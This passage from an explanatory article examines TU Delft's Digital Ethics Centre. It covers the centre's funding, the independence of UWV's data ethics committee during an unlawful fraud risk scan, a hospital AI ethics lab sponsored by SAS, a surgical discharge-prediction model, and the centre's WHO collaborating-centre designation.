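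Van de Poel had complained a year earlier that hardly anyone had systematically evaluated the approach in use, and this study partly fills that gap. The study does not show that trained officials produce fairer systems, and the researchers call for comparisons between settings and for studies that follow participants over time. Van de Poel also helped develop the method he was evaluating, so a test by outsiders would provide stronger evidence.

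### Money

TU Delft has not published a budget for the centre, although it published budgets for AiTech and the AI labs. Most members belong to existing departments, so those departments probably pay most of the salaries, but the university has not confirmed this.

Wielinga acknowledges funding for his paper from a collaboration between TU Delft and UWV, but does not give the amount or each side's share. TU Delft describes its work with Zuid-Holland and ICTU only as collaboration, which could mean money, access to staff and data, or both. It also does not say who pays for the defence post.

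### The UWV committee and its independence

The lack of figures matters most at UWV, where van den Hoven both advises the agency and supervises research that it helps fund. When UWV set up its Data Ethics Committee in 2022 with van den Hoven as chair, it also agreed to create a doctoral post at TU Delft, Computable reported. Van den Hoven became the student's promotor, or formal supervisor, and the advertisement for the post described the research as support for the committee. Wielinga joined the committee on 1 September 2022, according to TU Delft's *UWV (External organisation)*.

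A chair in this position could lose a research partner if he gives unwelcome advice, and UWV can point to a well-known ethicist when people criticise its systems. There is no evidence that the arrangement changed any advice, and it has the advantage that researchers on the committee learn how a benefits agency works. The committee also had a second external member from the start, Sandjai Bhulai, a professor of business analytics at VU Amsterdam.

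An early case for the committee concerned a risk scan that UWV had built to find people on unemployment benefit who were staying abroad without permission. UWV completed the scan's national rollout in May 2022. The scan used IP addresses, which can indicate where a person is. UWV had collected them through cookies on its websites without asking visitors for consent. Its data protection officer had warned about the cookies since 2020, but the scan's developers did not know that their data came from these cookies.

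As a safeguard, 30 per cent of the cases that officials received came from a random sample. Officials did not know which ones, so a high score could not prejudice them. They judged the scan's cases worth investigating four to five times as often as the random ones, but this did not make the scan's use of data lawful. UWV asked outside lawyers for advice in September 2022 and stopped the scan in February 2023, after receiving a draft of that advice. The lawyers also considered the structural use of IP addresses disproportionate.

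Members of parliament asked what the ethics committee had found. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2023), the lower house's record of written questions, the minister of social affairs answered that the committee had not completed any advice. UWV had started a human rights assessment in November 2022 and planned to send it to the committee, but halted it along with the scan. By then the scan had led to 3,600 follow-up investigations, 13 per cent of which ended in a fine or a demand for repayment. UWV later reopened 460 closed cases, according to NL Times' *Benefits agency re-examining 460 fraud cases over illegally collected data* (2023).

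The committee existed for about a year while the scan was running. It had the right to give unsolicited advice, but that right is of little use if a committee does not know where a system's data comes from. As in the childcare benefits scandal, the agency broke existing law. In this case, legal advice ended the practice before the ethicists had reported.

The minister also could not yet rule out indirect discrimination. She passed on UWV's assurance that its scans did not use characteristics such as sex or origin. Buijsman had explained to Delta that leaving out such data does not rule out discrimination, because if a government protects privacy by not recording nationality, nobody can check whether its system treats people with a second nationality differently.

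In September 2023 the consultancy KPMG evaluated the committee's first year at the committee's request. Everyone involved agreed that a careful ethics process was important, and most valued the discussions. But they found the purpose, scope and timetable unclear, and did not know whether UWV had to follow the committee's advice.

UWV's managers responded by proposing new rules to the board in *Stand van zaken en governance Commissie Data Ethiek* (2024). Under the proposal, an independent outside expert in ethics and technology chairs the committee. If the manager responsible for a system disagrees with the committee's advice, the two sides meet with a member of the board, and if they still cannot agree, the full board decides. The committee can take a question to the board at any time and reports to it twice a year. UWV also promised to involve the committee in relevant development work,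 which addresses the problem the risk scan had exposed.

These rules protect the committee from the managers whose systems it examines. They do not cover research funding or require members to disclose other ties to UWV or step aside because of them. The managers assured the board that adopting the rules would make it impossible for the committee to lack independence or work badly, though no set of rules can guarantee that.

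Critics of AI ethics warn of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language or advice to look responsible without changing much. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2025) discuss a narrower version, "fairwashing", in which technical tools create a false impression that a system complies with ethical values. *Algoritmische Rechtvaardigheid* (2024), a Dutch philosophy article, argues that removing bias from algorithms is important but does not address deeper injustices and power relations. These are general criticisms, not aimed at the Delft centre.

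Some of the centre's work is still open to the second objection, because choosing the fairest error rate for a fraud scan does not question whether the scan should be used. The committee has a broader remit. UWV asks it to consider a system's purpose, whether another solution would do and whether the system is proportionate, so it can object to having a scan at all. By February 2024 it had helped assess seven systems, including one for finding people who may not be applying for jobs effectively and one for helping to write medical reports. UWV did not tell its board whether the committee had advised against any of them.

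## Healthcare AI and the World Health Organization, 2022 to 2026

On 25 November 2022, six months after its launch, the centre held a workshop in Delft with the World Health Organization (WHO) on building values into medical AI. TU Delft's programme for the day, *Design for Values in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*, covered medical values such as compassion and avoiding harm, as well as explainability, trust and equal access to care.

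Van den Hoven opened the workshop by arguing that designers first need to be clear about what a medical system must do. According to TU Delft's *Recap Design for Values in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2023), other speakers came from a focus group that WHO ran with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. One of them presented software for assessing health algorithms anywhere in the world. Alessandro Bozzon of TU Delft spoke about what to do when values conflict. TU Delft reports talks and a discussion, but no agreed guidelines.

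### Van den Hoven and the WHO guidance

The relationship with WHO is older than the centre. In September 2019 WHO set up an expert group to identify the ethical problems of AI in health and propose principles for dealing with them. *Guidance of Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (Reis, 2022) lists van den Hoven among the group's 21 members. According to WHO's *Big data and artificial intelligence*, the group deliberated for eighteen months, and its work led to WHO's 2021 guidance.

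The guidance has six principles:

- protect people's autonomy
- promote well-being, safety and the public interest
- make systems transparent and explainable
- ensure that someone is responsible and accountable
- include everyone fairly
- keep AI responsive and sustainable

The guidance also makes 47 recommendations and includes checklists for designers, health ministries and healthcare providers. Nobody has published an account of who contributed what, so van den Hoven's influence is hard to judge. But WHO did take an interest in Delft's Design for Values method. Reis, who works on health ethics at WHO, lists a November 2021 joint workshop with TU Delft on the method's importance among WHO's efforts to spread the guidance.

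Designers still had to turn these principles into requirements. In June 2023 TU Delft (2023) announced a laboratory that would work on this inside a hospital.

### The laboratory with Erasmus MC and SAS

The Responsible and Ethical AI in Healthcare Lab (REAiHL) is a collaboration between TU Delft, the Rotterdam university hospital Erasmus MC and SAS, an American company that sells data analysis and AI software. SAS announced it in May 2023 and TU Delft followed on 20 June. Michel van Genderen, an intensive care doctor at Erasmus MC, initiated the lab. It is at the hospital's DataHub, which the intensive care department had set up to develop AI models, partly because it was short of nurses.

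Erasmus MC chooses the clinical problems and uses the resulting models. TU Delft works on turning values into design requirements and on showing whether a model benefits patients. SAS sponsors doctoral students. According to van Laar in *Erasmus MC and TU Delft open first healthcare AI ethics lab*, this allowed five of them to work there. It is unclear whether SAS pays for all five, and neither van Laar nor TU Delft says how much it pays. Van den Hoven, Buijsman and Jacobien Oosterhoff, who works on AI for healthcare systems, joined from Delft.

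The partners planned to start with intensive care and work towards a framework for the whole hospital. Van Genderen hoped that within three to five years a computer could help doctors decide whether further intensive care made sense for a patient. He said the model would advise and healthcare workers would remain in charge.

Diederik Gommers, professor of intensive care medicine and co-initiator of the lab, justified it by saying that less than 2 per cent of AI studies reach clinical practice, partly because ethics is lacking. The partners and the press have since repeated the figure with different meanings. In ICT&health's *TU Delft to advise WHO on deployment of AI in healthcare* (2025), it is the share of AI innovations that anyone uses, and in a 2026 account by Mondai it is the share of applications that get past the prototype. None of these accounts names the underlying study. ICT&health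 also attributes the low figure partly to a poor fit with hospital work, which better ethical requirements would not necessarily fix.

The lab has researched the principles themselves. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews how the literature on hospital AI deals with WHO's six principles. *The imperative of diversity and equity for the adoption of responsible AI* (Hilling, Ihaddouchen and colleagues, 2025) discusses biases such as lower diagnosis rates for Black women, and warns that clinical trials and datasets often favour rich, English-speaking regions.

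### Predicting when a patient can leave hospital

The partners' main practical example is DESIRE, a tool that predates the lab and predicts whether a patient can safely leave hospital soon after major surgery. According to *Predicting need for hospital-specific interventional care after surgery*, the study behind the model, many surgical patients stay longer than they need to. If doctors knew by the second day which patients would need no further treatment that only a hospital can give, they could move those patients to a nursing home to recover.

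The researchers first developed the model with data from 1,677 patients who had undergone gastrointestinal or cancer surgery. Its area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.88, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who needs an intervention than to one who does not.

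Van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues (2022) then tried the approach on data from three non-academic Dutch hospitals in *Optimizing discharge after major surgery using an artificial intelligence-based decision support tool*. They counted a patient as needing hospital care if, after the second day, the patient had an unplanned operation, a radiological intervention or intravenous antibiotics. They trained new models on local data rather than reusing the Erasmus MC model, and the best one scored 0.83. The study therefore supports the method, but a hospital that wants to use it has to train and check its own version.

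The best model identified 77.9 per cent of the patients who needed an intervention and correctly cleared 79.2 per cent of those who did not. If 300 out of 1,000 patients needed one, close to the rate in the study, the model would clear about 620 patients, including 66 who needed an intervention. It would hold back about 380, including 146 who could have left.

Whether 66 missed patients are too many is partly a moral question. A hospital can set the model to miss fewer patients, but then more people will occupy beds they do not need. The WHO principles of safety and well-being apply to both groups but do not set the threshold, so somebody has to choose it, as with the hens' floor space.

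In March 2025 van Genderen told ICT&health that, if the hospital met all the preconditions, patients could go home four days earlier on average and readmissions could fall by half. A clinical study was still to come. Erasmus MC registered *Evaluation of Clinical Effectiveness and Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Based Decision Support Tool*, a study of 103 patients with a start date of 1 June 2026. In May 2026 the registry listed it as not yet recruiting.

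In this study, the tool gives a yes or no on the second day after surgery, and the doctor reviews the patient independently and decides. The researchers will then count how many patients who transfer early to a rehabilitation area have a serious setback within 30 days, such as another operation, an emergency readmission or death. This is a sensible test of safety, but the study can't confirm either of van Genderen's figures, because it has no comparison group treated without the tool and length of stay is not among its registered outcomes.

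The study will also provide little evidence about equity, because it excludes people who cannot give informed consent in Dutch or English. Such rules are common, but they leave out some of the patients for whom a model trained on past records may work less well. Denise Hilling, the surgeon in charge of the study, is also first author of the article on diversity in healthcare AI.

### The joint centre

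A wider regional body, the Convergence Center for Responsible AI in Health Care, was active by early 2025. Its partners are TU Delft, Erasmus MC and Erasmus University Rotterdam, so, unlike the lab, it has no company among its founders. Its scientific directors are Buijsman, van Genderen and Evert Stamhuis of Erasmus University.

The joint centre connects researchers from all disciplines at the three institutions. Mondai's *Center for Responsible AI in Health Care* explains that widespread use of AI will require new policies, changes to clinical work and a broader medical ethics. The partners expected the centre to bring in new funding. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Responsible AI in Health Care* announced a three-day conference on the subject, held in Rotterdam in September 2025. The three directors and van den Hoven sat on the conference's scientific committee.

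Mondai says the partners want to "take full advantage" of the Digital Ethics Centre's status with WHO. The partners can work with the centre but do not share its status, because WHO does not allow institutions to hold a designation jointly or transfer one to another institution.

### The WHO designation

On 6 March 2025 WHO designated the Digital Ethics Centre as a collaborating centre on AI for health governance. WHO has more than 800 collaborating centres, which are institutions or parts of institutions that carry out agreed activities in support of its programmes. WHO (2026) traces the system to a 1949 decision to use the expertise of existing institutions instead of creating its own international research institutes.

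WHO calls Delft its first collaborating centre on AI for health governance, including ethics, although WHO's collaborating centre at the University of Miami had already helped organise an international consultation on the ethics of big data and AI in 2017.

In its announcement, quoted in MLO's *WHO partnership for AI ethics* (2025), WHO said that the centre would research priority topics and provide expert input for WHO's guidance and policymaking. It would also be a hub for education and advocacy, and share knowledge through regional and national workshops. Buijsman told ICT&health that the frameworks existed and that WHO now wanted help in "making this concrete".

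He also said that the centre had already drawn up frameworks with WHO for AI and generative AI in healthcare. The 2021 guidance came out before the centre opened, so van den Hoven's earlier work deserves much of the credit. According to CMM's *WHO Launches AI Collaboration Center for Healthcare* (2025), WHO recognised a "decades-long history" of research. That earlier work deserves much of the credit for this history too, because the centre was less than three years old.

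A first designation lasts four years from the date of WHO's official letter. If the letter has the same date as the ceremony, the Delft term ends in March 2029. WHO can renew the designation if WHO programmes still need the work and the collaboration has gone well.

The designation brings no automatic funding. WHO expects a collaborating centre to pay for the agreed activities from its institution's core budget and, if necessary, to raise more money elsewhere. WHO may contribute to an activity in some circumstances but must never be its only funder. TU Delft therefore gains recognition and access to WHO's network and takes on costs that it has not published.

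In this role, the centre can't represent WHO, sit on WHO's technical advisory groups or take over WHO's job of advising member states on policy and legislation. It can influence national policy mainly through its contributions to WHO guidance and its training workshops.

### Generative AI and mental health

On 29 January 2026 the centre held an online workshop on generative AI and mental health, with more than 30 experts from several countries. Buijsman, Caroline Figueroa and Leontien de Roode organised it. It was an official event in the run-up to the India AI Impact Summit, with support from WHO.

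The immediate concern was that people, especially young people, were turning to chatbots for emotional support, although nobody had designed or tested many of these products for that purpose. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) gives three recommendations from the workshop:

- Governments, health systems and companies should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern. Their response should cover all generative AI, including products that are not intended for mental health.
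- Impact assessments and monitoring of AI should include mental health, from short-term clinical measures to long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.
- Developers should design mental health tools together with specialists and people who have experienced mental health problems, including young people. The tools should rest on good evidence and suit the user's language and culture.

The first recommendation applies most broadly. A rule limited to therapy apps would not cover a general chatbot that a teenager uses for homework and then starts confiding in.

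According to Mondai, the organisers wanted to develop initial guidelines for responsible use. The recommendations are a start, but they are not yet specific enough for a developer to follow. They do not set out when a chatbot should direct someone to a crisis service, or who is accountable if it fails to. Figueroa said at the workshop that agreement on both was urgently needed. One participant called for independent investment to test the effects of these systems. Such testing would also be needed before anyone could set defensible limits, for example on emotional dependence.

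### The consortium and its results so far

WHO is setting up a consortium of collaborating centres on AI for health, with institutions from all six of its regions, to help countries adopt AI responsibly. The Digital Ethics Centre and the joint healthcare centre hosted a meeting of candidates for membership at TU Delft from 17 to 19 March 2026. WHO reported that the institutions had aligned their priorities and agreed on initial ways of working together, but gave no details of either.

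The hosts also brought in Dutch officials, hospital staff and companies. Roland Driece, director of international affairs at the Dutch health ministry, said these issues were fairly new to international policy discussions and needed better diplomacy. Hylke Kingma of KPMG argued that changing one hospital at a time would not transform healthcare, and admitted that it was hard to prove the value of a public-private network to all its members.

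WHO's report of 20 March appears to be the latest public account of the consortium. There has been no sign since then of a formal launch, a list of members or a joint publication, although work may have continued in private.

The practical effects of the wider programme are similarly hard to find. There is no documented case of a hospital changing its routine care because of the lab, or a government changing its policy because of the centre's work with WHO. No WHO guidance issued since the designation is known to have changed because of it. The 2021 guidance remains the clearest contribution by anyone at the centre. The lack of documented effects is not yet evidence of failure, since the designation has more than two years to run and DESIRE only recently reached the clinical study stage.

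### Working with a supplier

In 2018, van den Hoven said in a video talk to a WHO bioethics summit that medical ethics had to engage with the digital world and its ties to industry. It had to do so, he said, without compromising on ethics under pressure to maximise profit (Delft Design for Values, 2018). That advice applies to the lab with SAS, which is a software company.

Involving a software company makes good practical sense. SAS pays for research that the hospital and university might not otherwise have funded. Its engineers know what software can do and what hospitals ask for, and the company can build workable requirements into products that other hospitals use. Philosophers who write requirements without such a partner may find that nobody implements them.

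The argument against SAS's involvement is that the company has an interest in what the lab finds. In its May 2023 press release, SAS presented the lab together with SAS Viya, which it called its "flagship trustworthy AI platform", and listed Viya's tools for detecting bias and explaining decisions. SAS was already working with Microsoft and Erasmus MC on data-driven applications across the hospital. Its sales would benefit if the lab set a requirement that Viya meets, but not if the lab found that a hospital should not use a predictive model at all.

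SAS also took part in the research. Two of its employees co-wrote the 2022 DESIRE validation. Reggie Townsend, who heads SAS's data ethics practice, co-wrote the article on diversity and the review of WHO's principles. Reis of WHO, van den Hoven and Buijsman also co-wrote the review, so the standard-setter, its collaborating centre and a supplier all helped assess how well the field follows the standard. The journal articles disclose these affiliations. There is no evidence that SAS changed a result, and the greater risk is that its involvement influences which questions the researchers choose to ask.

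Under WHO's rules, a collaborating centre should not accept support from a company with a direct commercial interest in the outcome of its WHO work, or company money for the salaries of staff assigned to that work. It generally should not take company money for anything related to WHO's standards and guidelines. The institution has to declare such ties before WHO designates it.

WHO knew about the lab and mentioned it in its announcement of the designation. But *REAiHL Lab*, a page on the website of the Dutch AI research network ICAI, describes the lab's mission as deriving design requirements from the WHO principles, which is very close to what Buijsman said WHO wanted from the centre. The rules on WHO activities need not apply to the SAS-funded students' posts if they do this work only for the lab, but the funding is hard to reconcile with those rules if the work is also part of what the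 centre agreed to do for WHO. The announcement is too general to show which is the case.

A clearer boundary between the two programmes would help, as would more funders. WHO prefers funding from several competing sources when a company has an indirect interest in a centre's work. Van Genderen said in 2023 that the lab would invite more parties to join, starting with the hospital's patient council. In August 2026, ICAI still listed only the three original partners.
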